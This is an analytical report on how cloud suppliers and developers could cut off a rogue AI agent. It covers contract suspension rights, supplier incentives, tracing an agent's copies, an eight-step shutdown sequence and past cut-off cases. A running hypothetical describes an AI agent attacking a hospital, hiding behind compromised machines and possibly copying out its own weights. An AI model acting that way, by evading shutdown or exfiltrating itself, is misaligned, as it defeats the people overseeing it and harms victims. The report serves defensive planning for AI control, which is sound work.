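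The provider can probably act faster than that. A non-cancelable period normally prevents a party from ending the contract without a reason, but not from ending it over a serious breach. Standard cloud terms also allow immediate suspension for security risks or misuse, and SpaceX probably kept at least some of these rights. But a large customer might have negotiated narrower suspension terms, so the standard ones are weak evidence of what this contract says.

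Musk's condition would add something to the exit clause only if it worked faster or applied during the non-cancelable periods. Otherwise SpaceX could give notice without having to prove that anyone had harmed humanity. The condition would also be hard to apply. If an agent broke into a few hundred organisations, it would harm people, but Anthropic's lawyers could argue that this falls well short of harming humanity. AWS's standard wording, "security risk" to a third party, would easily cover the same attack. Musk's post also leaves open who decides whether the harm has occurred and whether Anthropic gets a chance to stop the agent first.

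SpaceX could cut off the machines regardless of the contract's terms, because they are in its own data centres. In an emergency, its staff might act first and leave the legal questions for later. The contract matters because it determines how much that decision could cost.

### What a cut-off would cost the supplier

The agreements bring SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, or about $103 million a day. If Anthropic did not have to pay while its machines were off, a three-day suspension would cost SpaceX about $310 million.

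SpaceX reported that 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue came from one unnamed customer, "Customer B". *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that this customer is Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors put the amount at about $5.03 billion of the $14.58 billion total. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would then account for almost half of the total.

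A suspension might at first cost SpaceX nothing, rather than $103 million a day, if the SpaceX agreements let it keep billing during a justified suspension, as AWS's standard terms do. If SpaceX suspended Anthropic by mistake, it would probably have to give up the fees and might also owe damages. A supplier therefore has a financial reason to wait until it is sure, which could delay a shutdown when the only evidence is a single phone call from a hospital.

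Dependence on one customer should do little to deter a supplier from a narrow cut-off, but much more to deter it from a complete one. The June terms covered about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month, or about $3,850 per chip. Stopping 4,000 of them would have put roughly half a million dollars of fees at risk each day, which SpaceX could easily afford. However, a narrow cut-off usually needs the developer's help.

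The larger risk for SpaceX is that Anthropic leaves afterwards. If both agreements would otherwise run to May 2029 and Anthropic left them at the end of May 2027, SpaceX would lose 24 months of payments, or about $74 billion. SpaceX implied in its answer to the SEC that it could replace much of this by renting the machines to another customer. This was more plausible when the payments were $1.25 billion a month, although Kowalski's report that Google wants more capacity somewhat supports it.

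A complete cut-off could cost Anthropic even more. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing power and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At that ratio, $103 million of computing power supports about $178 million of sales a day. The true figure is probably lower, because SpaceX appears to supply most of Anthropic's short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. Even so, Anthropic would have a strong reason to cooperate with a supplier that threatened to switch it off, whether or not the threat was reasonable.

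### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some suppliers would lose more than cloud fees in a shutdown. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon has put $18 billion into Anthropic and that Google has an option to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter. If a public shutdown wiped out a tenth of that gain, Amazon would lose about $5 billion on paper, even if it lost little in cloud fees.

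Amazon and Google also sell access to Anthropic's models. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. A cloud company that stopped every copy of Claude on its machines would be withdrawing a product from its own customers.

These investments give suppliers little formal control over Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic's registration statement describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that carries no vote except where the law requires one. Amazon, whose stake is capped at 12%, could not use such shares to make Anthropic's board withdraw a dangerous model. Amazon's influence comes from the machines it supplies, and using that influence would lower the value of its own investment.

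Google has the most complicated position. It supplies Anthropic with chips and cloud services, invests in it, competes with it through Gemini, and rents computing power from SpaceX. Anthropic's customers might suspect Google of trying to help Gemini if it suspended Anthropic over a real attack, and the victims might suspect it of protecting its investment if it didn't.

Money also flows from developers to suppliers. When CoreWeave announced its first contract with OpenAI, worth up to $11.9 billion, it agreed to issue OpenAI $350 million in stock (CoreWeave, 2025). This made OpenAI a part-owner of a company that might one day have to shut down OpenAI's systems. The contract is worth much more than the stake, so it gives CoreWeave a stronger reason to keep OpenAI happy.

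Nvidia has given CoreWeave some protection against losing a customer. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) describes an agreement that runs through 2032 and requires Nvidia to buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use. This could make CoreWeave less reluctant to end a customer's contract. The agreement might not help during a suspension, when the machines are idle but the customer still has a right to them.

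### How lenders and insolvency affect control

Many suppliers borrow to buy their chips and expect to repay the loans from their customers' payments. A CoreWeave loan agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, which publishes company filings, includes the OpenAI contract among its defined terms. Lenders in such deals usually want the right to approve any decision by the borrower to end or weaken the customer contract. A provider might be free to suspend a customer for a few hours but need a lender's consent to terminate the contract. If the customer's payments stopped during a long suspension, the provider could also default on its loan.

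Broadcom is both supplier and lender to Anthropic. It designs chips, leases them to an Anthropic subsidiary and will accept up to $42 billion in notes, or promises to pay later, in place of rent. According to Rijo, the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, rising to 13% for those Anthropic issues during a "Breach Period". The higher rate penalizes a breach, adding $40 million to the first year's interest on a $1 billion note, but it does not stop a running model. Anthropic warns in its filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026).

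In another arrangement, a separate company raises money, buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, Google sells the chips and owns part of Anthropic, Broadcom guarantees the debt, and the investment firm Apollo sponsors the company that buys the chips. None of these roles by itself gives a company access to the machines' controls.

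Anthropic plans to use more leased chips in dedicated buildings, partly to replace expensive short-term capacity. A developer that leases chips this way may have no cloud account for anyone to suspend. Shutting down its system would then depend on the developer's own controls or, if those failed, on much blunter measures by whoever runs the building. Cloud providers' contractual powers could therefore become less useful as the largest models move to these machines.

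Some suppliers may never deliver the capacity. In its November filing, Anthropic put its total commitments at about $895.4 billion. Almost a quarter of that, $213.8 billion, depends on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, buildings or permits, or can be terminated. One commitment to the cloud company Lambda, worth $34.9 billion, ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. In October, Musk predicted that many of the 200 or more specialist AI clouds would go out of business or merge. Musk runs a competitor to them and has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic also considers its suppliers' access to credit a risk, according to the filing.

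If a provider filed for bankruptcy in the United States, the filing would automatically bar its lenders and most other creditors from seizing its chips or other property without the court's permission. Managers would usually keep running the machines under the court's supervision, or a trustee would take over. Somebody would still have the power to stop an agent, but the hospital's warning might reach a company whose engineers had left and whose new managers did not know which customer used which machines. Later, the provider could ask the court to release it from an unprofitable contract, which could leave a model without computers for reasons unrelated to safety.

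A developer's bankruptcy could instead make it harder for a provider to shut down an agent. US law generally stops a supplier from ending a contract merely because its customer has filed for bankruptcy, even if the contract allows it. A provider that wanted to terminate the contract over a rogue agent might first need the court's permission. Lawyers could dispute whether an emergency suspension also needed permission, and a cautious provider might leave the agent running until that was settled.

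### Whether a supplier would use its power too little or too much

A supplier that gets a third of its revenue from one customer has a reason to hope that a warning is wrong. It could ask for more evidence, accept the developer's assurances or stop a few machines when it should stop them all. This incentive is a reason to expect hesitation, but it isn't evidence that SpaceX or any other supplier has let a dangerous system run. A supplier also has reasons to act, because an agent that attacks hospitals from its data centres could damage its reputation, prompt investigations and threaten its other customers.

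A rival that supplies computing power could also cut it off when there is no danger. *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says the investor Chamath Palihapitiya described such a case in November. If computing power became scarce, he said, SpaceX could cancel its agreements with Anthropic and offer new ones at two or three times the price. Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. At the full rate, its monthly bill would rise from $3.1 billion to between $6.2 billion and $9.3 billion. Musk replied that the terms worked both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if computing power became cheap and plentiful.

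A right to suspend within hours would give a rival much more leverage than a 90-day exit. Anthropic could use three months to move some work to other suppliers, but it could not replace hundreds of thousands of chips within hours. If the grounds for suspension were as vague as harm to humanity, SpaceX could threaten to suspend service just before Anthropic released a model that competed with Grok. Anthropic might win the legal dispute months later, but its customers could have left by then. There is no public evidence that SpaceX has made such a threat.

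The market for chips partly determines which danger is greater. When chips are scarce, SpaceX can easily find another customer, so it has less reason to tolerate a dangerous one and more opportunity to exploit a harmless one. When chips are plentiful, losing Anthropic would hurt SpaceX far more, giving it a stronger reason to leave the machines on. Whether the same contract gives the supplier too much power or too little could therefore change from year to year.

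A ninety-day notice period protects Anthropic from a sudden commercial threat but is too long to stop an agent that is attacking a hospital. A separate emergency clause could let the supplier act within hours, but only against defined dangers, and require it to restore service promptly once they had passed. SpaceX and Anthropic may already have agreed on such a clause. They could publish it without revealing what either company pays for chips.

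## Finding every place where the system runs

Every power to cut off service, under a standard or negotiated contract, applies to particular accounts and machines, so somebody has to know which ones the system uses. The developer in the running example could name its three providers from memory, but the full list of accounts and machines is longer, and other companies hold much of it.

### What belongs on the list

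The machines the developer rents itself are the easiest to find. Its engineers use scheduling software to decide which server loads which model, so that software should have a record of every copy at all three providers. The record may still be missing some copies, for example if a researcher loaded the model onto a few servers under a separate account for an experiment and forgot to shut them down. The developer can check the record against bills from the providers, which charge for forgotten servers too.

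The developer might also let a cloud company resell its model. In a marketplace such as Amazon Bedrock, AWS customers send requests to models from several developers and pay AWS for the answers. The cloud company runs the model and bills the users, so it knows how many copies are running and which accounts use them. The developer may not be able to log in to those machines. If the agent uses the model through the marketplace, the developer could switch off every server it rents without stopping the agent.

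Some customers, such as banks and defence agencies, want the model on hardware they control, sometimes with no internet connection. The developer knows who received the weights, but only the customer knows how many copies it has started. The developer has to ask the customer unless it has built in a remote switch. The hacking firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario was roughly this kind of customer.

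Backups are easy to forget because they don't run. A developer may keep copies of the weights in several regions, along with older and compressed versions. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one shrinks a one-terabyte file to 500 gigabytes. The smaller file has a different digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a search for the original's fingerprint would miss it.

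Many agents run as programs on users' own computers and send requests to the model over the internet. The developer can see the accounts, keys and internet addresses used, but not the computers themselves. It can stop answering an agent's requests, which leaves the program idle unless someone connects it to another company's model. If a software firm builds a product on the model and sells it to 50,000 users, all their requests may come through one key, so the developer may see a single customer.

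| Where the system is | Who holds the list | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines the developer rents | The developer; each provider knows the machines but not which model is on them | The developer or the provider |
| Cloud marketplaces | The cloud company | The cloud company, perhaps at the developer's request |
| Private deployments | The customer; the developer knows who received the weights | The customer, or whoever runs its building |
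| Backups | Whoever made them | Whoever controls the storage |
| Agents on users' machines | Users and their employers; the developer sees accounts | Users can stop the program; whoever serves the model can stop answering it |

This inventory covers only authorised copies and the programs that use them. Nobody would have listed an unauthorised copy. Even a complete list of copies does not show who is using them, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when it could not sort its users by nationality.

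### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

A cloud provider knows at least the name on each account. Heim and Egan (2023) point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that it also knows how much computing power each customer uses, because it charges for it. The provider can count the chips, measure their electricity use, and record how much data enters and leaves each machine and where that data goes, but encryption usually hides what the data contains.

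Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could probably use these measurements to recognise large-scale training and large-scale inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Training typically keeps thousands of chips working in sync for weeks, with constant traffic between them. Inference uses small groups of chips with little traffic between the groups, and its electricity use tends to rise and fall with the users' working day. A provider that rents the developer 4,000 chips could therefore tell that the chips were answering requests, but not which model they were running or for whom.

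Traffic records can narrow the search if a victim supplies a starting point. Suppose the hospital reports that an intruder entered its patient database from a particular internet address at 3:12 in the morning. The provider that owns the address can look up which rented machine was using it at that time and find the agent's program there. That machine's records show regular exchanges with another address, which is the entry point to the developer's model. The provider can't trace the requests any further, because software behind the entry point passes each one to whichever copy of the model is free. The developer can trace them if its logs show which key came with each request, and it can then cancel that key instead of stopping thousands of copies.

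An agent could make this search much slower by attacking the hospital through a computer it had already taken over. The hospital's records would then lead to another victim, and investigators would have to examine that victim's records before they could find the agent.

According to Heim and colleagues, providers currently can't verify the details of a workload, such as the data a customer used to train a model, without looking at the customer's code or data. Contracts such as AWS's also discourage them from looking. If the customer encrypts its files and keeps the keys, the provider's staff may be unable to read them even when the contract allows it.

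### Resellers and confidential computing

The company that pays a provider may be renting the machines to somebody else. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports on Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips. A reseller can appear in its supplier's records as a single customer even if it has hundreds of its own. If the developer in the running example rented through a reseller, the provider might never have heard of the developer. Suspending the reseller's account would stop the developer's machines, but it could also cut off every other firm using that account.

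A cloud provider's management software can ordinarily read the memory of a rented machine. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts that memory and keeps the key inside the chip, so the provider's administrators see only scrambled data. This protects a developer's weights from theft by the provider's staff or by a hacker who has broken into the provider's systems, but it also stops the provider from checking which model is loaded. The provider can still switch the machine off or disconnect it from the network.

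The same technology could eventually make models easier to identify. A chip can issue a signed statement of exactly what software it has loaded, a process called attestation. The developer could use these statements to prove that a server held an approved version of its model, without revealing the weights. Heim and colleagues thought this might become possible with further research. These services would help most with customers who want to prove what they are running. A server without a statement could be running anything, so a provider would learn little from a missing statement unless it required one from every large customer.

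### The case for giving providers more duties

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should use compute providers much as they use banks, which check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Regulators otherwise depend heavily on what AI companies choose to report about themselves. Few providers are large enough to support the most advanced models, and each typically serves several AI companies, so a government could oversee many developers through a handful of firms.

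Their proposal gives providers four roles. As securers, they would protect weights and data centres from theft and attack. According to the paper, existing security is good enough against opportunistic intruders but not against skilled, persistent and well-funded ones. As record keepers, they would keep information about customers and their use of computing power, which could help investigators trace an incident. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and compare what a customer says it is doing with the type and amount of computing they observe. As enforcers, they would slow, limit or cut off a customer that broke the rules.

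The paper's scheme would protect privacy mainly by limiting who it covers and what providers collect. It would cover only the few companies whose use of computing power suggests they are building or running the most advanced systems. Providers would mostly use billing and hardware data they already have. Regulators could see high-level usage figures on request, but the details would stay confidential unless an enforcement action or court case required them. Spot checks might be enough for less risky work, with continuous monitoring for the riskiest. The paper notes that data protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals and place fewer limits on data about companies.

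That last point is weaker for models that answer requests than for models in training. Records of a training run mostly concern one company's machines, while records of a popular chatbot's traffic can show when each of millions of people used it, even without the text. A provider could avoid most of this problem by recording only totals for each customer instead of individual connections, but totals wouldn't help it trace the attack on the hospital.

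The scheme would also miss parts of the inventory. The paper's definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to ready-made models, so a marketplace like Bedrock would fall outside it, although the paper says the same roles could be useful there. The definition does cover companies that run models in their own data centres, because otherwise a developer could escape oversight by calling its computing "internal".

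A developer could also divide its work among several providers so that none of them sees the full amount. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the names their customer lists share without revealing the rest. The three providers in the running example could use it to discover that they all serve the same developer. The comparison would fail if the developer had opened its accounts through three subsidiaries with different names, unless each provider had first checked who owned them.

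### Rules on identifying customers

The United States has tried to require some of these checks since January 2021. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which invoked emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign account holders. President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models. The department based its proposal of 29 January 2024 on both orders, according to the text on Justia (2024).

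The US Commerce Department's proposed rule would have required US cloud infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report large AI training runs (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). It would also have allowed the Commerce Secretary to prohibit or restrict service to customers from particular countries.

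The proposal seems to have stalled. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records that the consultation closed on 29 April 2024 and lists no later step. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, describes the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*), which removed one of the proposal's two legal bases.

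Even if the rule had been finished, it would have done little to help the shutdown in the running example. It would not have covered a US developer. The reporting duty applied to training, and Biden's order initially set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or individual calculations. A single copy running on eight chips, each performing a quadrillion calculations a second, would take about 400 years to reach that threshold.

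The duties that the government adopted in 2026 come from export controls and aim to keep advanced chips away from China. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) attaches conditions to certain licences for exporting chips to China, including a requirement that the company receiving the chips check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. In June, two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

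A much broader rule took effect on 19 November. Until then, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, that cloud computing was not subject to its rules. The new rule, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the site will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Data centres have to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership or control from those countries.

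Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined speed. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 16 chips per copy, a customer could run 47 copies of the one-terabyte model without reaching it. The government counts data centres that operate as a linked network together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading one customer across them. Operators that already provide this much computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

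The rule gives operators a strong reason to find out who is behind a reseller and to add up each customer's chips across sites. Both would help in an emergency. But an operator can comply without learning which model a customer runs. The rule also gives it little reason to look further once it has established that a customer has no links to the restricted countries. The United States still appears to have no general requirement for cloud companies to identify customers who run advanced AI.

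### Why the number of copies matters

SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which Anthropic rents, has more than 220,000 chips. One copy of the one-terabyte model might need 8 to 16 of them, depending on their memory. A copy fits on one server with eight 192-gigabyte chips. With 80-gigabyte chips it would need 13, which takes two eight-chip servers. A site with 220,000 chips could hold at most 27,500 copies at 8 chips each, or 13,750 at 16. The real number would be lower, because the developer would keep some chips for training, other models or spares.

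An agent needs very few of these copies. The OpenAI incident in July involved about 1,200 agents. If one copy can handle 50 conversations at once, 24 copies could serve all of them. At 8 chips each, those copies would use 192 chips, less than 0.1% of the site's total, so the provider would be unlikely to notice them in its electricity or billing data.

Switching off part of the site would therefore do little to stop the agents. If the provider stopped 99% of the 27,500 copies, the remaining 275 would still have more than ten times the capacity the agents need. Paying customers would lose nearly all their service. The agents might slow down because they would be competing with those customers for the remaining capacity, but they could continue. To stop them at this site, the provider would have to switch off every copy, or the developer would have to reject the agents' requests.

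The count also helps show whether a shutdown is complete. Suppose the developer's records show 25,000 copies on 200,000 chips, while the provider's meters show all 220,000 chips working. The other 20,000 chips could hold another 2,500 copies. Those chips may be doing something harmless, such as training a smaller model, but someone has to find out before declaring the system off. Spotting this discrepancy requires records from both companies.

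Stopping one model while leaving the others running is harder still. The developer may have a new model on some servers and an older, safer one on the rest, and its software may move the models between servers during the day. From the outside, the servers look much the same. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account, which providers do routinely, as "highly feasible", but they rate cutting off a particular model as currently impossible without looking at the customer's code or data. They also suggest turning off only the workload that causes concern, but a provider can do this only if it knows which machines to stop. In a marketplace, the cloud company knows this because it loaded the model itself.

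A provider acting alone can stop either the machines that a victim's report leads to or everything in the developer's account. The reported machines may hold only the agent's program. Stopping the whole account is quicker and more certain, but it would also shut down the older model and any training in progress. If the developer keeps its request logs in the same account, its engineers could also lose the records that show which key the agent is using.

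## Cutting off a customer: the steps and what past cases show

A company that has traced an attack to particular accounts and machines still has to shut them off in an order that preserves the logs and doesn't lock out the engineers it needs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes general guidance for computer security incidents, which tells responders to contain the attack, remove whatever the attacker left behind and then restore service. Responders can follow much the same sequence for an AI agent, but they also have to deal with the model's weights.

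### The order of the steps

| Step | One agent | One model | Whole account | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name who decides | The developer's engineer on duty | A senior manager at the developer | The provider's security team or the developer's executives | Conflicting orders, or none |
| 2. Preserve logs | The agent's requests and its program's actions | Request logs from every route to the model | Login, billing and network records | Missing hours; the developer's and provider's records disagree |
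| 3. Revoke credentials | The agent's keys and any derived from them | Every key that gives access to the model | All logins except a few for responders | A cancelled key still works, or a new one appears |
| 4. Isolate the network | Block the program's server | Close the model's entry points | Block all traffic except the responders' own | Data still leaves the machines |
| 5. Stop the machines | Stop the program and anything that restarts it | Unload every copy | Stop everything | Copies reappear; chips still draw power |
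| 6. Lock weights and backups | Needed only if the agent could read them | Block access to every stored version | Block all storage but keep its contents | Somebody opens or copies a file after the lock |
| 7. Confirm the stop | Victims see no new activity | Test requests fail on every route | The provider's meters show no load | An unexplained login or request |
| 8. Set conditions for restart | A corrected program with fewer permissions | A small group of users first | One part of the account at a time | The original behaviour returns |

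Somebody has to take charge first, because every later step can hurt paying customers and staff will hesitate if they might be blamed. In the running example, the engineer on duty could reasonably stop one agent without asking anybody. Withdrawing the model would cut off customers at all three providers, so most developers would want a senior manager to approve it.

Responders should then copy the logs, since stopping a machine wipes its memory and an agent whose keys stop working might delete whatever it can still reach. They need records of the requests the agent sent to the model and the actions its program took with the answers, and two companies may hold these records. The files are fairly small. If each of 1,200 agents had produced 50 megabytes of text, copying it at one gigabit per second would take eight minutes. Eight minutes is still too long to leave an agent inside a hospital's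 network, so one team should copy the logs while another goes on to the next step. The copies should go to an account for which the agent has no credentials.

Revoking credentials is usually the fastest way to limit the damage, and it affects nobody else if each agent has its own keys. But revoking a key doesn't always revoke the credentials derived from it. On AWS, some temporary credentials can keep working for up to 36 hours after the key that created them is disabled, unless an administrator also adds a rule to reject them. Responders closing a whole account must keep a few logins for themselves to carry out the remaining steps.

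Isolating the network can stop an agent from using passwords nobody knows it has and connections it has already opened. On AWS, changing the firewall rules for a single machine doesn't immediately interrupt an open connection, so an agent that was halfway through copying a file might finish. Changing the rules for the surrounding section of the network cuts the connection at once. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a gateway for agents' traffic, with rules that can deny an agent access to particular tools. If a responder left these rules in test mode, they would log denials without blocking the agent.

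If the agent can read the model's weights, responders should isolate the network before revoking credentials. A single server in a modern AI data centre can send data at 100 gigabits per second, fast enough to copy one terabyte in 80 seconds. Blocking outgoing traffic first may interrupt service for every customer on those machines, but the developer can restore service later and probably can't recover stolen weights.

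Stopping the machines is hard because large systems run under software that automatically replaces any copy that stops, even one that somebody stopped on purpose. Responders therefore have to set the intended number of copies to zero before they stop any. If they stop 2,000 copies and 50 are running again a minute later, they have probably missed the setting in one region.

Google Cloud offers a less drastic way to stop a single agent. Customers can run agents in isolated machines called sandboxes, save a snapshot of a sandbox's files, and pause the sandbox without losing them, which is convenient for investigators. But a customer can resume a paused sandbox in seconds, so responders need to remove everyone else's permission to resume it.

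Locking the weights prevents new copies of the model from starting. Responders should usually block access to the weights file rather than delete it, because investigators may need the model to find out why the agent behaved as it did. If the developer encrypted every stored version with the same key, disabling that key makes them all unreadable, including backups in other regions. Disabling the key doesn't affect copies saved without encryption.

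The people who confirm the shutdown should not rely on the same screens as the people who carried it out. The hospital can check whether the intruder has come back, the provider can read its electricity meters, and the developer can send test requests through every route that customers use. They should keep checking for several days, because a program that runs briefly once every 24 hours will appear inactive most of the time.

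The developer and its providers should agree on conditions for restarting before anybody asks for the service back. Otherwise the company losing the most money will push for an early restart, and nobody will have a clear reason to refuse. Reasonable conditions for the agent in the example would be new keys with fewer permissions, a test showing that the developer has fixed the cause, and a supervised first run.

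### Four cases involving ordinary customers

Cloud companies have cut off large customers before, for reasons unrelated to rogue AI. Three of the four cutoffs described below were deliberate, and the fourth was the provider's mistake.

| Case | Trigger | Time taken | Contract ground | Legal challenge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS and Parler, January 2021 | Posts encouraging violence | About a day after notice | Breach of the customer agreement and acceptable use policy | Judge refused an injunction | Parler was offline for about five weeks |
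| Microsoft and Nayara Energy, July 2025 | EU sanctions | Four days after the sanctions | None made public | Lawsuit in Delhi | Microsoft restored service after about eight days |
| Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Press reports of mass surveillance | Seven weeks after the first report | Ban on mass surveillance of civilians | None known | Microsoft disabled some services; the unit had reportedly moved its data |
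| Google Cloud and UniSuper, May 2024 | Google's configuration error | No warning | None | None known | Full service returned after about two weeks |

AWS had complained for several weeks about violent posts on Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS emailed Parler to say it would suspend the account just before midnight the next day. Parler sued, arguing among other things that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. The contract also let AWS suspend or terminate immediately, and Parler had not denied breaching it.

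That ruling decided only whether to grant temporary relief, but temporary relief is what matters to a company that is offline. The company waited ten days before the court denied its request. A developer whose account AWS suspended over a rogue agent would probably face the same difficulty, especially if the agent had plainly broken into other companies' systems.

AWS also promised to preserve Parler's data and help move it elsewhere. This was considerate to a departing business, and Parler eventually reopened with another host. Doing the same for an AI agent with access to its own weights would be dangerous, because with a day's notice and a connection of one gigabit per second, the agent could copy a one-terabyte file ten times.

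Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The European Union imposed sanctions on it on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft cut off its email and other office software four days later. Nayara complained that Microsoft had given it no notice and had cut off access to its own data, although it had paid for its licences and neither Indian nor US law required the cut-off. It moved its email to an Indian provider and went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, so the court never decided whether Microsoft had the right to suspend them.

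The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped, though Microsoft may have been about to restore the services anyway. A provider that acts on a doubtful reading of foreign law can be sued in the customer's country within days. A developer could also sue to get a dangerous system back online, and the judge would have very little time to learn about the danger.

Microsoft moved much more slowly against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that the unit was storing a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Other services to the Israeli military continued. Microsoft confirmed parts of the reporting from its own business records, which is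 good evidence that a provider can investigate a customer without reading its data. But the process took seven weeks, and Microsoft depended on journalists to tell it what to look for.

By then the archive was gone. The Guardian reported that the unit moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of a data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article. If it moved all 8,000 in a week, it copied a terabyte roughly every 75 seconds, and at that rate a one-terabyte AI model could be copied out in just over a minute. Blocking outgoing traffic at the start of the review might have prevented the transfer, but Microsoft would have had to do this to a government customer before it knew whether the reports were true.

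The UniSuper case shows how a cloud provider can delete a customer's data by accident. UniSuper is an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. When Google staff set up one of UniSuper's private clouds, they left a field blank in an internal tool, and the tool gave the cloud a fixed term of one year. When the term ended, the system automatically deleted the cloud without warning. UniSuper had copies in two places, but both were part of that private cloud and were deleted with it. Members could not use their online accounts for about a week.

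Google deleted a single UniSuper private cloud. Many early reports wrongly suggested that it had deleted the entire account. The fund recovered with the help of backups at another provider and in a separate Google storage service. In an AI shutdown, responders would have to find such backups, because an operator could delete everything on its main system, see the chips go idle and still leave a complete model in storage at another company.

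### How Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 shutdown is much closer to the problem of stopping a hosted AI system. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Only a small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5.

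Amazon researchers soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, which he did on Thursday 11 June, and both models were offline by Friday night.

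Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that before that happened, officials spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern Time, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not explain. The models were still running when the deadline passed.

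The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred every foreign national inside or outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign-national employees. Herrera and Nolan report that the letter also warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic objected publicly but complied.

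Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m. AWS posted a matching notice at 9:26 p.m., according to *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) by the outage tracker Pingoru, and Axios reports that users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The process took about four hours and 40 minutes from the order, or nine hours from the first deadline call. Much of the delay came before anyone had decided to switch the models off, and some of the time was spent on discussions with officials, so the technical work may have been much quicker.

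#### What happened on partner clouds

The government sent its order to Anthropic, which then had to get other companies to act. AWS (2026) had explained at launch that its customers could reach Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's own marketplace, or through a version of Anthropic's platform that Anthropic operated and AWS billed for. Anthropic could close its own platform but needed AWS's help with Bedrock. AWS wrote in a status notice, preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Other models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, stayed available.

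GitHub (2026), which offered Fable 5 in its Copilot coding tool, suspended the model across all its products the same day and also left the other Claude models running. Google Cloud's release notes record the model's arrival on 9 June but not its suspension or return. Anthropic later promised to "re-enable access" on Google Cloud and on Microsoft's AI marketplace, which implies that both had also withdrawn the model.

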